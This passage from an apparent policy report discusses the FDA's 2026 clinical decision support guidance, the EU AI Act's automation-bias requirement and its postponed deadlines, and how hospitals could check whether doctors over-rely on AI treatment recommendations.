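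The FDA reads the third condition as covering a list of options, even a ranked one, but not a single directive. Watson's colored list would probably have qualified. The 2026 guidance adds an exception. The FDA does not intend to enforce its device rules if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) notes that the guidance does not define how developers should decide when a single recommendation is clinically appropriate. This gap is serious for an advisor trained at one hospital, because the hospital's experts may believe that only one treatment is appropriate when experts elsewhere would choose another.

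Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act addresses automation bias, the tendency to rely automatically or too much on a system's output. It requires providers of high-risk systems to enable the people who oversee them to remain aware of this tendency, particularly when the systems provide recommendations for human decisions.

That requirement does not apply yet because an amendment postponed the obligations for high-risk systems. The amendment took effect on July 27, 2026, according to Garrigues' *AI Digital Omnibus Regulation has been published*. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new dates as December 2, 2027, for stand-alone systems in listed fields and August 2, 2028, for AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover. An advisor that counts as a medical device would probably fall under the later date.

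A developer can warn doctors about automation bias on the screen or in a training course, but doctors who know about it may still follow bad advice. To find out whether they do, a hospital would have to review a sample of the recommendations they accepted.
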